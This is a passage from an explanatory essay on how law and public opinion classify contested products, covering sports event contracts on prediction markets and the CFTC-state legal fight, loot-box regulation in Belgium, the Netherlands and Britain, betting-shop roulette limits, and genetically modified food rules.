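Congress could still ban a licensed exchange's product if trading in it angered an influential industry. In 1955 two traders bought up most of the onions in Chicago, bet that the price would fall and then flooded the market. By March 1956 a 50-pound bag of onions sold for about ten cents, less than the empty bag cost. Growers blamed futures trading in general, and Congress banned onion futures in 1958. The ban is still in force, although economists who compared onion prices before and after it found little evidence that futures had made prices less stable. In 2010 Congress also banned futures on films' box-office takings, weeks after the CFTC had approved the first such contracts. Onion growers campaigned for the first ban and Hollywood studios for the second, and neither campaign depended much on support from the general public.

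By the 1990s, banks were privately trading huge volumes of swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. A court might have ruled that a swap was an illegal off-exchange future or a wager under an old state law. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 removed that risk by exempting many private derivatives from most federal regulation and expressly overriding state gaming and bucket-shop laws that might have applied to them. That preemption clause mainly protects private deals. Companies that sell sports contracts on registered exchanges rely instead on a clause that gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over trading there and does not mention gambling laws.

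In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market where traders would buy contracts on political and economic events in the Middle East. It hoped the prices would forecast events better than analysts could. Sample contracts on the project's website covered the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. Senators attacked the market as a trade in death, and the Pentagon dropped the plan a day later, before any regulator or court had to decide whether the contracts were lawful.

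Congress returned to such contracts in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. The Act brought swaps under federal supervision and added a rule for event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The CFTC may bar an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity illegal under federal or state law, or something similar, if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who helped write the Act's rules on derivatives, told the Senate that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl "would be used solely for gambling".

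### Listing a contract without permission

In 2011, the CFTC used this power to impose a flat ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the text of its Rule 40.11 prohibited exchanges from listing any contract that involved gaming or the other named activities. The agency admitted that gaming was hard to define and left it undefined.

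The rule operated alongside a procedure that made new contracts easy to list. Before 2000, an exchange had to show the CFTC that a new contract was not contrary to the public interest. The agency asked whether people could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing "on more than an occasional basis". The 2000 act replaced this review with self-certification, in which the exchange declares that a contract complies with the law. Trading can then start as early as the next business day. As with self-assessment under the EU's AI Act, the company makes the initial decision about compliance and the regulator has to catch mistakes afterwards.

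For two decades this made little difference to event contracts. Registered exchanges had offered them since the 1990s on subjects such as insured storm losses, bankruptcies and the weather, but listed an average of only five new ones a year between 2006 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service counts 131 new contracts in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. The growth came from prediction markets, online platforms that specialise in event contracts. Sports reportedly make up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, one of the largest of these platforms.

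The CFTC did not approve sports contracts so much as stop objecting to them:

- **2020:** An exchange certified contracts on National Football League (NFL) games. CFTC staff drafted an order barring them as gaming, and the exchange withdrew them before the commissioners voted.
- **2023:** The CFTC barred Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, reasoning that staking money on an election is itself gaming.
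- **2024:** A federal judge overturned that order. In the judge's reading, a contract "involves" gaming only if the underlying event is a game, and an election is not one.
- **January 2025:** Another exchange certified contracts on sports championships. The CFTC opened a review and asked it to suspend trading. The exchange refused, and the agency took no further action.

The flat ban was in force the whole time. After the administration changed in 2025, the CFTC dropped its appeal in the election case, and in February 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have tightened the ban. Kalshi had helped build the case against sports contracts when its lawyers argued in the election dispute that contracts on games were unlikely to serve any commercial purpose.

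### A contract and a bet with the same payoff

Suppose a contract on the home team costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the team wins. A buyer gains 40 cents if the team wins and loses 60 cents if it does not. American sportsbooks quote odds on a favourite as a negative number, the amount a customer must stake to win $100. At odds of −150, the customer stakes $150 and either wins $100 or loses the stake. Somebody who instead buys 250 contracts at 60 cents also pays $150, and receives $250 if the team wins, a profit of $100. If p is the probability that the team wins, the expected profit on each contract is:

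p × 0.40 − (1 − p) × 0.60 = p − 0.60

The buyer breaks even if the team has a 60% chance of winning, and so does the sportsbook's customer, since 150 ÷ 250 = 0.60.

The two products are priced differently. On an exchange, a buyer at 60 cents needs a trader willing to take the other side for 40 cents. Together they put up the dollar that one of them will receive, and the exchange earns its money from fees. A sportsbook sets both prices itself. It might offer the home team at −150 and the visitors at +130, so a $150 stake on the home team wins $100 and a $100 stake on the visitors wins $130. The first bet breaks even at 150 ÷ 250, or 60%, and the second at 100 ÷ 230, or about 43.5%. These chances add up to 103.5%, and the extra 3.5 points are the sportsbook's margin. A trader can also sell a contract before the game ends. Many sportsbooks let customers cash out early too, but at a price the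 sportsbook chooses.

Sports contracts can also work as insurance. Suppose a restaurant near the stadium will make an extra $4,000 if the home team reaches the final, and traders put the chance of that at 60%. The owner could spend $1,600 on 4,000 contracts that cost 40 cents each and pay $1 each if the team fails. The owner would then receive $4,000 either from the contracts or from the extra business, and would keep $2,400 after subtracting the cost of the contracts.

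Whether this makes sports contracts financial products depends on how many buyers resemble the restaurant owner. A market made up almost entirely of fans with opinions about football would probably have failed the test that the CFTC applied before 2000. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, answers that financial markets are full of people with opinions about prices. He told Axios that if Kalshi is gambling, "you're basically calling the entire financial market gambling". Christie made much the same comparison in 1905 and lost, though it was arguing that the exchange's trades were gambling too, whereas Kalshi denies that either is.

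### What the CFTC says makes the difference

The legal dispute is over the meaning of "swap". The Dodd-Frank definition covers payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A football final has such consequences for hotels and restaurants, so a contract on the result seems to qualify. But a sportsbook bet on the same final would then qualify too, and sportsbooks and casinos across the country would have been selling swaps outside registered exchanges, which federal law does not allow for ordinary customers. States have used this result to argue that Congress cannot have meant the definition to cover sports bets at all.

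In October 2026 the CFTC responded with a rule and a proposal. The rule, which took effect on 19 October, excludes casino games and sportsbook bets from the definition of a swap. The proposal would include event contracts on sports, politics, culture and the weather. VitalLaw's *CFTC*, a legal news report from that month, gives the agency's reasons for the distinction. Gamblers usually accept the house's price, whereas traders on an exchange set prices between them. On an exchange, a third party also routinely takes over the obligation to pay, which protects each trader if the other defaults, and gambling has no such arrangement. The CFTC also argues that Congress gave no sign of wanting to cover gambling, that states and tribes have historically licensed it, and that nobody in the derivatives industry calls a casino bet a swap.

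The difference in pricing does not settle the classification. Betfair has long run an exchange where customers bet against one another at prices they choose, and Britain licenses it as gambling. Kalshi also sometimes takes part in transactions on its own platform, according to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026). The historical arguments could support the states as easily as the CFTC, because until recently hardly anyone in the derivatives industry called a bet on a football game a swap.

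The October exclusion depends on whether a state or tribal gaming authority supervises the seller and whether the sale takes place on an organised exchange, not on what the transaction does economically. The same wager on the same game is therefore gambling when a licensed sportsbook sells it and a financial contract when Kalshi does. Under this kind of test, who should supervise a product depends largely on who already supervises it, although Holmes also relied on the setting of a trade, and different supervisors do provide different protections.

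A separate rule deals with which event contracts the CFTC may bar. The draft of June 2026 defined gaming as a recreational or entertaining activity with rules and measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Under this definition, football contracts do involve gaming, which the CFTC and some prediction markets had denied in court. The draft then treated them as generally acceptable, because their prices might provide useful information. It was hostile to some other contracts:

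- Contracts on terrorism, assassination and war were "highly likely" to be against the public interest.
- Contracts on games of pure chance were likely to be, because their prices reveal nothing useful.
- So were contracts on players' injuries, referees' decisions, fights, single plays and games below college level.

The CFTC approved the final rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, describes a two-step public-interest test that replaces the blanket bans, and reports that the CFTC had proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers a day earlier.

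### What the polls found and who paid for them

Three organisations with a stake in the subject paid for the main polls. The American Institute for Boys and Men, which worries about gambling among young men, commissioned one from Ipsos, as reported in Axios' *Prediction markets more like gambling than investing, Americans say*. Gambling Is Not Investing, a group backed by the gaming industry, which competes with prediction markets, paid for Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The prediction market industry's own Coalition for Prediction Markets paid a Republican firm and a Democratic firm for the polls described in Mueller's *Polls* (2026).

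| Pollster and sample | Sponsor | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos, 2,363 adults | American Institute for Boys and Men | What is prediction market trading closer to? | 61% gambling, 8% investing, 18% a mix, 12% neither |
| Morning Consult, 15,029 adults | Gambling Is Not Investing | Is it gambling to "invest" in who wins a sports event on a prediction market? | 81% yes, 11% no, 9% not sure |
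| Fabrizio's firm, Republican voters | Coalition for Prediction Markets | Federal or state oversight? | 48% federal, 27% state |
| Global Strategy Group, Democratic voters | Coalition for Prediction Markets | Federal or state oversight? | 45% federal, 35% state |

Wording explains part of the gap between Ipsos's 61% and Morning Consult's 81%. Ipsos asked about prediction markets in general and offered "a mix" and "neither" as answers, while Morning Consult asked about sports and offered only yes, no and not sure. Morning Consult had just asked the same people to classify the same activity with investing as one of the choices, and 70% chose gambling. The share rose by 11 points when investing was no longer offered. Respondents had also already answered questions about lotteries, casinos and sportsbooks, which may have put gambling in their minds. Even so, the wording least favourable to the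 sponsor still produced a large majority, and in the Ipsos poll more than seven people chose gambling for every one who chose investing.

The polls on oversight don't contradict this because they measured something else. Morning Consult asked whether prediction markets should follow the same state gaming rules as licensed sportsbooks, and 81% agreed. The coalition's pollsters instead asked people to choose between state and federal oversight, and more chose federal. Someone can want Kalshi to answer to a federal agency and also to obey state rules on age limits and problem gambling. If roughly 46% of the public prefers federal oversight and 81% wants state gaming rules to apply, at least 27% must hold both views (46 + 81 − 100). The share could be much higher, though the polls covered somewhat different populations.

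Only 29% of adults in the Morning Consult survey thought the CFTC was well equipped to regulate sports betting products, while 34% thought it was not and 37% were unsure. In the Democratic firm's poll, just 8% of voters wanted to ban prediction markets, and 67% said adults should decide for themselves whether to use them. Most Americans seem to want these products legal but subject to gambling rules, so the mismatch is permissive even though few people want a ban.

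Many respondents knew little about prediction markets. One in five adults told Ipsos they were very or somewhat familiar with them, and about 4% had used one in the past six months. In the Morning Consult survey, 17% had traded on one in the past year. The Democratic firm reported that 52% of voters under 35 had used them at some point. Age and the longer period explain some of this difference, but 52% is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. Support for a particular regulator could shift as more people use these markets or lose money on them.

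### State enforcement and the split between courts

States had a strong legal basis for objecting. In 2018 the Supreme Court sided with New Jersey and struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from authorising sports betting. Most states have since legalised it, with their own licences, taxes, age limits and advertising rules. Kalshi offers contracts on the same games nationwide without state licences, including in states where sports betting is illegal.

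Nevada's gaming regulator ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts there in March 2025, and other states followed. Kalshi sued several of them. *Prediction market roundup* (Rybaltowski, 2026) reports that New York sought $36 billion from the company in July 2026. The CFTC has joined cases on the side of the prediction markets and has sued states itself.

In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, according to Vladeck, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies. A lenient classification usually makes compliance easy, but Kalshi could follow every federal rule and still face criminal charges because Utah and the federal government had classified its product differently.

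The courts have disagreed too. Kalshi argues that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over trading on registered exchanges, and that a national exchange cannot operate under fifty sets of gambling rules. It adds that the special rule of 2010 would make no sense if exchanges could never list contracts involving gaming. The states reply that they have always had the power to regulate gambling, and that Congress would have said so if it wanted to take that power away, as it did for private derivatives in 2000. They read the special rule as evidence that Congress wanted to keep gambling off the exchanges.

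The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, sided with Kalshi in April 2026 (Grigera Naón, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, 2026). The Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio, and the Ninth, which includes Nevada, ruled for the states. Two associations of gaming regulators complained that the same Kalshi contract is shielded from state law in New Jersey but not elsewhere (Tupikova, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi Case*, 2026).

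The CFTC's attempt to settle the matter by rule produced more opposition. In November the attorneys general of 43 states and the District of Columbia asked it to widen the exclusion for gambling and withdraw its proposal to treat event contracts as swaps, according to Tupikova's *State Attorneys General Urge CFTC to Withdraw Swap Rule* (2026). The June draft had disfavoured the most repellent contracts, such as those on deaths and injuries, but this did not satisfy them. Roth's cases suggest that removing the worst versions of a product can calm its opponents, but this is less likely to work when they want authority over the whole product.

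The CFTC's procedure may have made matters worse. Its exclusion for sportsbooks took effect on publication, and it invited comments only afterwards. For its proposal on event contracts, it asked for comments first. Tyler's account of legitimacy would predict less resentment of the proposal, but the attorneys general objected to its content, which is closer to what Robinson would expect. The comparison is weak because the exclusion also gave states something they wanted.

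### The petitions at the Supreme Court

On 2 September 2026, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. Ohio led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in urging the Court to take the case, and the NFL and the Cabazon Band, a Native American tribe in California, supported the request, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). As of 9 November, Vladeck counted three pending petitions from two of the three appeals court cases.

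In a brief filed on 7 December, Kalshi accepted that the appeals courts disagree but asked the Supreme Court to let the new December rule take its course first (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026). One of its lawyers, William Havemann, argues that the rule makes the Ninth Circuit's decision moot (Sieroty, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, 2026). The Court had not yet decided whether to hear any of the cases.

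The rule may carry less weight than Kalshi suggests. Yang reports in *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case* that the rule explicitly puts sports contracts under federal jurisdiction. But its title and the June draft concern which contracts the CFTC should bar, and an agency can set conditions for a product without settling whether states may also regulate it. The October proposal addresses jurisdiction more directly. Since 2024, federal courts have also had to interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to an agency's reading, although Congress did give the CFTC some power to define "swap" further.

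Delay would help Kalshi. The Supreme Court usually has to accept a case by January to hear it in the current term, so waiting could postpone a decision by a year while trading continues in much of the country.

### Public judgment, tax revenue, tribal rights and competitors

A large majority calls sports contracts gambling, and most states are fighting to regulate them that way. The timing suggests that public opinion did not cause the states' actions. Nevada acted in March 2025, about a year before the Ipsos and Morning Consult polls, and even in 2026 most Americans knew little about prediction markets. Officials were applying existing gambling laws, and no mass campaign had asked them to.

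Tax revenue gives many states a motive to sue. New York taxes mobile sportsbooks' gaming revenue at 51%, so it loses $51 in gaming tax for every $100 of that revenue that moves to Kalshi. Some of the litigation is about taxes on Kalshi's income, and a state that wants a share of the money presumably does not object to the product itself. In the Morning Consult survey, 78% agreed that prediction markets should pay the same taxes and fees as sportsbooks, so a state that sues for revenue can also claim to be doing what voters want.

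Money cannot be the whole explanation, because Utah brought felony charges even though it has no gambling revenue to protect. Its constitution forbids the legislature to authorise games of chance, and the state has no lottery, casinos or sportsbooks. The most likely explanation is a long-standing moral objection to gambling, which is strong among members of the state's largest church. That objection also makes Utah a poor guide to national opinion, since most Americans would license sports betting rather than prosecute the people who offer it.

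Tribal governments have a separate grievance about sports contracts that does not depend on how the public classifies them. In 1987, the Cabazon Band won the Supreme Court case that confirmed tribes' right to run gambling on their land where the state did not prohibit it outright. The next year, Congress passed a law under which tribes negotiate agreements with states for casino-style games. Some of these agreements give tribes exclusive rights to certain kinds of gambling in return for payments to the state. A phone app that takes bets statewide reduces the value of those rights.

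Competitors of prediction markets have paid for much of the public argument. The gaming industry funded the Morning Consult poll, and both gaming and financial interests fiercely opposed the CFTC's June proposal (Marquez, 2026, *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*). This fits Roth's suspicion that companies encourage repugnance when it benefits them. But their interests can change quickly. DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest American sportsbooks, launched prediction markets in late 2025, and a company that can sell both products has less reason to care how the law classifies them.

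Money and connections also influence the prediction markets' side. The Trump administration has strongly backed them, and the president's eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., became an adviser to Kalshi in January 2025. The industry's coalition chose to ask voters which regulator they preferred, a question that favoured it, rather than whether sports contracts are gambling. No pollster has asked the same question before and after the rules, so there is no way to tell whether people are coming to accept sports contracts as finance.

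Public opinion probably matters most because it protects officials who already had other reasons to act. Most state attorneys general are elected, and one who sues Kalshi on behalf of a state treasury or a tribe can say the lawsuit is about unlicensed gambling, since most voters consider the contracts gambling. The lawsuit would be harder to defend if 81% of adults called them investments. A settlement could help show what motivates the states. If Kalshi agreed to pay state gaming taxes and follow state age limits, and most states then dropped their cases, revenue and consumer protection would look like their main concerns, though Utah would probably continue to prosecute.

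## Gambling: loot boxes and betting machines

Sports contracts pay out in money, which makes them easy to compare with bets. Loot boxes are harder to classify because players stake real money on chance but usually cannot win money. A loot box gives a video game player a random item, such as a weapon, an outfit or a footballer for a virtual team. Players can earn some boxes by playing, but the dispute is about the ones they buy, either directly or with a virtual currency that costs real money.

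Around 80% of the highest-grossing games in Western countries sell random rewards (Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues, *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games*, 2026). In a British survey of nearly 2,500 children, 45% had spent money on loot boxes (press release from DCMS, the culture department, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, 2026).

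Suppose a box costs £2 and has a 1% chance of containing the character a player wants. On average the player will need 100 boxes, which cost £200, but about 37% of players who buy 100 boxes will still not have the character (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

### Money or money's worth

Under Britain's Gambling Act 2005, a game of chance generally counts as gambling only if the player can win money or something worth money. The Gambling Commission decided that loot boxes fall outside this definition when players can use the prizes only inside the game, and the French regulator took a similar view. Spending £200 on loot boxes to get a character is therefore not gambling if the character has to stay in the player's account, but it may be if the player can sell the character for cash.

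Zendle and Cairns point out in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019) that players sell their prizes, sometimes on specialist trading websites. The British and Danish regulators accept that loot boxes with tradable prizes can be gambling, but neither had taken enforcement action when the legal scholar Leon Xiao reviewed the law in 2022.

Without the money test, a packet of football stickers might count as gambling, and the games industry likes to compare loot boxes to chocolate eggs with a toy inside. But the test does not measure harm. Zendle and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more gambling problems, whether or not they could cash out their prizes. Other researchers have often found the same correlation, which may partly arise because people with gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes. In 2022 the British government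 accepted the association but said that research had not established a causal link.

### What players and parents think

The strongest early opposition came from players, who protested in 2017 against paid loot boxes in *Star Wars Battlefront II*. The publisher, Electronic Arts, removed the paid boxes shortly before the game's release. Many players were angry that rivals could pay for an advantage, a complaint that gambling law would not address.

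Brooks and Clark (2019) surveyed two small groups of gamers, and most people in each group called loot boxes a form of gambling. The samples were not representative, and there is much less evidence of what the general public thinks about loot boxes than about prediction markets. Two British parliamentary committees recommended in 2019 and 2020 that gambling law should cover loot boxes, but politicians' views are weak evidence of public opinion.

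Britain thus probably classifies loot boxes more permissively than gamers would, and may classify them more permissively than the public would. Many parents have little basis for an opinion, since a third of the more than 2,300 in the government's survey lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes.

### Belgium and the Netherlands

Under Belgian law, a game can count as gambling even if its prizes have no monetary value. In 2015 the country's highest administrative court ruled that an online casino game needed a gambling licence, although players could not win money. The Gaming Commission applied the same broad definition to paid loot boxes in 2018 and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them. The "ban" was therefore a new reading of a 1999 law and did not need a vote in Parliament.

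The Dutch regulator looked for prizes that players could trade. In 2018 it examined ten games and found that four broke the law, according to *Gacha Game* (2022). It later ordered Electronic Arts to change its FIFA football games or pay penalties of up to €10 million. Players buy packs of random footballers for their teams, and some sold those footballers outside the game.

The highest Dutch administrative court overturned the penalty on 9 March 2022. It held that opening a pack was not a separate game, because players mostly obtained and used the packs as part of a football game that depended on skill. The same packs could thus be illegal gambling in Belgium but lawful in the Netherlands. Courts elsewhere have disagreed too. *Heavy spenders in digital games*, a study of adolescents' spending, reports that players in Austria had won three cases against loot box sellers.

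### Testing the Belgian ban

Several large companies complied with the Belgian regulator. Electronic Arts, Blizzard and 2K stopped selling loot boxes there, and Nintendo withdrew some games altogether. Xiao wanted to know whether the rest of the market had also complied.

For *Breaking Ban* (2023), Xiao selected the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the Belgian App Store in May 2022, as ranked by an analytics company. He set out his hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, which made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards for the results it gave. He planned to travel to Belgium, set the phone's account to the Belgian store and play each game for up to an hour. If he found no paid loot box in that time, he would record the game as having none.

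His protocol ruled out buying boxes, because Belgian law also forbids knowingly taking part in unlicensed gambling. He planned instead to photograph the purchase screen and Apple's request for payment. Games such as *Roblox*, in which users create and sell their own content, would count as selling loot boxes unless the company had told users not to offer them in Belgium.

Xiao expected that, if the ban had worked, no more than two of the 100 games would contain loot boxes. He found random paid rewards in 82. Among games rated suitable for players aged 12 and over, the share was 80.2%.

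Xiao had assumed that a Western country without restrictions would have a rate of 65%, based on earlier surveys in Britain and Australia. The Belgian rate was significantly higher, but this does not mean that the ban increased sales. *What are the odds?*, by Xiao, Henderson and Newall, provides a closer comparison. It found loot boxes in 77 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain in June 2021, five points below the Belgian rate. With lists of this size, that gap could easily be due to chance. The Belgian count also included simulated casino games, which at least one earlier British survey had left out.

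Xiao then tested whether users could get round the restrictions. He planned to take a phone to Belgium with the British versions of *Hearthstone*, *Brawl Stars* and *Genshin Impact* installed, and then to switch the phone's account from Belgium to Britain and download the British versions there. He was able to reach British loot boxes from inside Belgium. One poker game blocked purchases by checking the location of the internet connection, but a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, got past the check. At Brussels airport, the block failed for a time even without a VPN.

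Some players use such methods. In a survey that Xiao and colleagues cite, at least 13.3% of Flemish 11- to 18-year-olds who open paid loot boxes said they had got round the restrictions. Many more didn't need to, since most of the top games sold the boxes openly.

The ban may still have had some effect, since Xiao had no count of Belgian games from before it. Karhulahti (2022), who managed the study's peer review, pointed to Finland's law on cycle helmets in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"*. Helmet use there slowly rose from 35% to 60%, even though officials had announced that they would not fine anyone. Xiao also did not ask companies why they continued to sell loot boxes. Some may have thought the regulator was wrong or not known about its decision.

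Publicity also changed some companies' behaviour. *Empires & Puzzles* and *Roblox* restricted purchases in Belgium within weeks of the first press reports in August 2022, as Xiao notes in *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work*. Publishing a list of offenders may be a cheap way for a poorly funded regulator to increase compliance, at least among companies that care about their reputation.

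### A ban without inspectors

The Belgian regulator lacked the resources to enforce its decision. In September 2022 it called a general ban "difficult to enforce" and suggested that licensing loot boxes might protect players better. By December 2024 it had concluded that a ban was "not desirable", according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, although the boxes remained illegal.

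Companies continued to advertise to Belgian customers. Xiao and colleagues searched Meta's public archive of advertisements between October 2024 and February 2025 for 372 games known for loot boxes or simulated casino play. Of these, 174 were advertised in the Netherlands, which had no such ban, and 170 of those were also advertised in Belgium. The 1,574 Belgian advertisements they examined had a combined reach of more than 4.5 million. Xiao and colleagues call the advertisements "suspected" illegal because no court has ruled on them, and some may have shown only parts of the games without loot boxes or simulated casino play.

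Acemoglu and Jackson's point about reporting helps to explain why so few companies stopped. Players want the boxes and may have broken the law by buying them, so they have little reason to report the sale. Apple and Google, which could remove the games, earn commission on the sales. A player who suffers serious harm has more reason to act. One man spent €67,813.03 in ten months on loot boxes in *Top War: Battle Game* and then sued Apple. In January 2025 an Antwerp court agreed that the game's loot boxes were illegal gambling, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The court asked the EU's highest court whether Apple could be liable, but the parties settled before that court could answer.

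A strict classification can therefore be legally sound and respond to a popular complaint, yet barely change the market if the regulator cannot afford to enforce it. New York City has had a similar problem with its law on hiring algorithms. The loot box ban may even do some harm by giving parents a false sense of security. Xiao also fears that it rewards companies that ignore it, since players may move to their games when companies that obey it withdraw. That is plausible, but a reviewer pointed out that the data did not show players moving.

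### Protecting children without deciding what a loot box is

Newer rules mostly don't depend on whether loot boxes are legally gambling. They protect children or require sellers to publish the odds.

| Place | Approach | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | Paid loot boxes are unlicensed gambling | Illegal but widely available |
| Britain | Most loot boxes are not gambling | Voluntary industry rules, with a stronger plan due in January 2027 |
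| Brazil | No loot boxes in games aimed at children or likely to attract them | Law in force since March 2026 |
| European Union | No sales of loot boxes to under-18s | Proposal of 11 November 2026 |
| South Korea | Companies must publish the odds | Law in force since March 2024 |

The European Parliament and member states still have to agree to the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), the biggest open question is how many games will count as aimed at minors. The dispute over what counts as "gambling" could therefore give way to one over what counts as "aimed at minors", and companies would again have an interest in the narrowest reading.

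Britain first relied on the industry to regulate itself. The trade body Ukie published guidance in July 2023, but few companies followed it. None of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games asked for parents' explicit consent before letting children buy loot boxes, according to a research summary published by the Royal Society (2025). Only 23.5% of games disclosed loot boxes in their marketing, and 8.6% consistently disclosed the odds. *Better than industry self-regulation* reports that South Korea had more success with a legal duty that officials actively enforced. Britain's voluntary code and Belgium's criminal ban seem to have had similar results, so the strictness of a rule seems to matter less than whether anyone checks that companies follow it.

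On 4 December 2026 the British government published a four-point plan on loot boxes, covering age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting. Ukie agreed to lead the work. The government will consider legislation if progress is too slow (Tupikova 2026, *UK Loot Box Plan*), but it has not changed the definition of gambling.

### Roulette in the betting shop

Britain's dispute over betting machines also began with classification. Fixed-odds betting terminals, which appeared in betting shops from 1999, let customers play roulette on a screen, although roulette was a casino game and casinos faced much tighter rules. Bookmakers argued that the terminals were not gaming machines, because a computer outside the shop generated the numbers and customers were only betting on the result.

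In 2003 the bookmakers accepted a code that limited them to four terminals per shop and £100 per spin. The Gambling Act 2005 settled the legal argument by classifying the terminals as gaming machines, but it kept those limits, so little changed for customers.

The terminals allowed a spin every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. Roulette on them returned about 97% of stakes on average, so a player betting £100 on every spin would stake £18,000 an hour and lose about £540. With a £2 limit, the same player would lose about £11. Few customers played at the maximum for a whole hour, but critics called the machines the "crack cocaine" of gambling.

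The Campaign for Fairer Gambling led the opposition. Its main funder was Derek Webb, who had made a fortune by inventing a casino poker game. Dozens of local councils also called for a £2 limit, as did the trade body for amusement arcades, whose members competed with betting shops for customers. As Roth would expect, some opponents had something to gain, but that does not make their case wrong.

In March 2018 the Gambling Commission advised a limit of £30 or less for roulette. The government chose £2 that May, but later planned to introduce it only in October 2019. In November 2018 the minister responsible, Tracey Crouch, resigned over the delay, and within two weeks the government agreed to bring the date forward. The £2 limit took effect on 1 April 2019.

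Some bookmakers quickly introduced roulette-style games with much higher stakes. The Gambling Commission warned them, and they withdrew the games within days. Stopping these games was much easier than policing loot boxes in Belgium, because betting shops are local, a few large companies own most of them, and each company needs a licence that the regulator can take away.

Roulette on the terminals had earned bookmakers more than £1 billion a year before the cut, and that income then collapsed. Some customers moved to slot games on the same machines, which already had a £2 limit. In July 2019 William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. Britain had roughly 8,300 betting shops in March 2019 and fewer than 6,000 five years later, though the pandemic and the growth of online betting also contributed to the decline.

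It is harder to tell whether people gambled less or suffered less harm, because shops closed for the pandemic within a year of the change and gamblers could play slots on their phones with no legal limit on stakes. Britain introduced a £5 limit for online slots in April 2025 and a £2 limit for players aged 18 to 24 the following month.

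## Biotechnology: modified food, cultivated meat and embryo research

Bookmakers defended their roulette terminals by pointing to how the machines worked rather than how customers used them. Biotechnology raises a similar question, because a law on new foods can be based on either the food itself or the method used to make it. American regulators mostly assess the food and European regulators the method, so the same modified maize can be ordinary food in Iowa and a specially regulated organism in France.

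### Judging the food or the method

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most American food, issued its *Statement of Policy* in 1992, when companies were preparing to sell the first genetically modified crops. Scientists make these crops by inserting genes, often from another species. Under the policy, a food's legal status depends on its characteristics and intended use, not on how it was produced. The agency argued that breeders had long created new varieties by less precise methods, such as using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. It knew of no evidence that genetically modified foods were more dangerous as a class than other foods.

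A company that adds a gene to a tomato decides for itself whether the substance the gene produces needs FDA approval. If the substance closely resembles proteins, fats or carbohydrates that people already eat, the company can sell the tomato without approval. If it differs significantly, as a new protein sweetener would, the company must apply to the FDA as it would for a food additive. Since 1996 the FDA has offered voluntary consultations before sale, according to its *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information*, and it can take unsafe food off the market afterwards.

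The FDA applied the same reasoning to labels. A tomato with a peanut protein would need a label unless there was enough evidence that the protein could not cause an allergic reaction. Genetic modification alone would not normally require a label, because the FDA did not consider the breeding method a material fact about the food. Many shoppers disagreed, and most of the later American dispute was about this point.

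In the European Union, by contrast, a crop falls under special rules simply because it was genetically modified. Each modified organism needs its own risk assessment and authorisation before anyone may sell or grow it. Member states vote on applications, so public opinion can influence the result.

Public opinion in Europe was hostile to modified food from early on. The first American modified soya reached Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness, so the public put little trust in official assurances about food. Activists destroyed trial crops, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands. In the EU's 2010 survey on biotechnology, opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by more than two to one.

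In response, European governments stopped approving modified crops. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes this as a political decision to wait for stricter rules. Nobody adopted it formally, and the EU denied that it existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which hears disputes between trading countries. A WTO panel found that a moratorium had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed approvals (WTO, 2006). The panel also found that several member states had not properly assessed the risks before banning products the EU had already approved.

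Governments that could not prove a risk later gained other grounds for a ban. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) lets a member state prohibit the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or cultural traditions. These reasons must be separate from the health and environmental risks that the EU has already assessed, and scientists remain responsible for that assessment.

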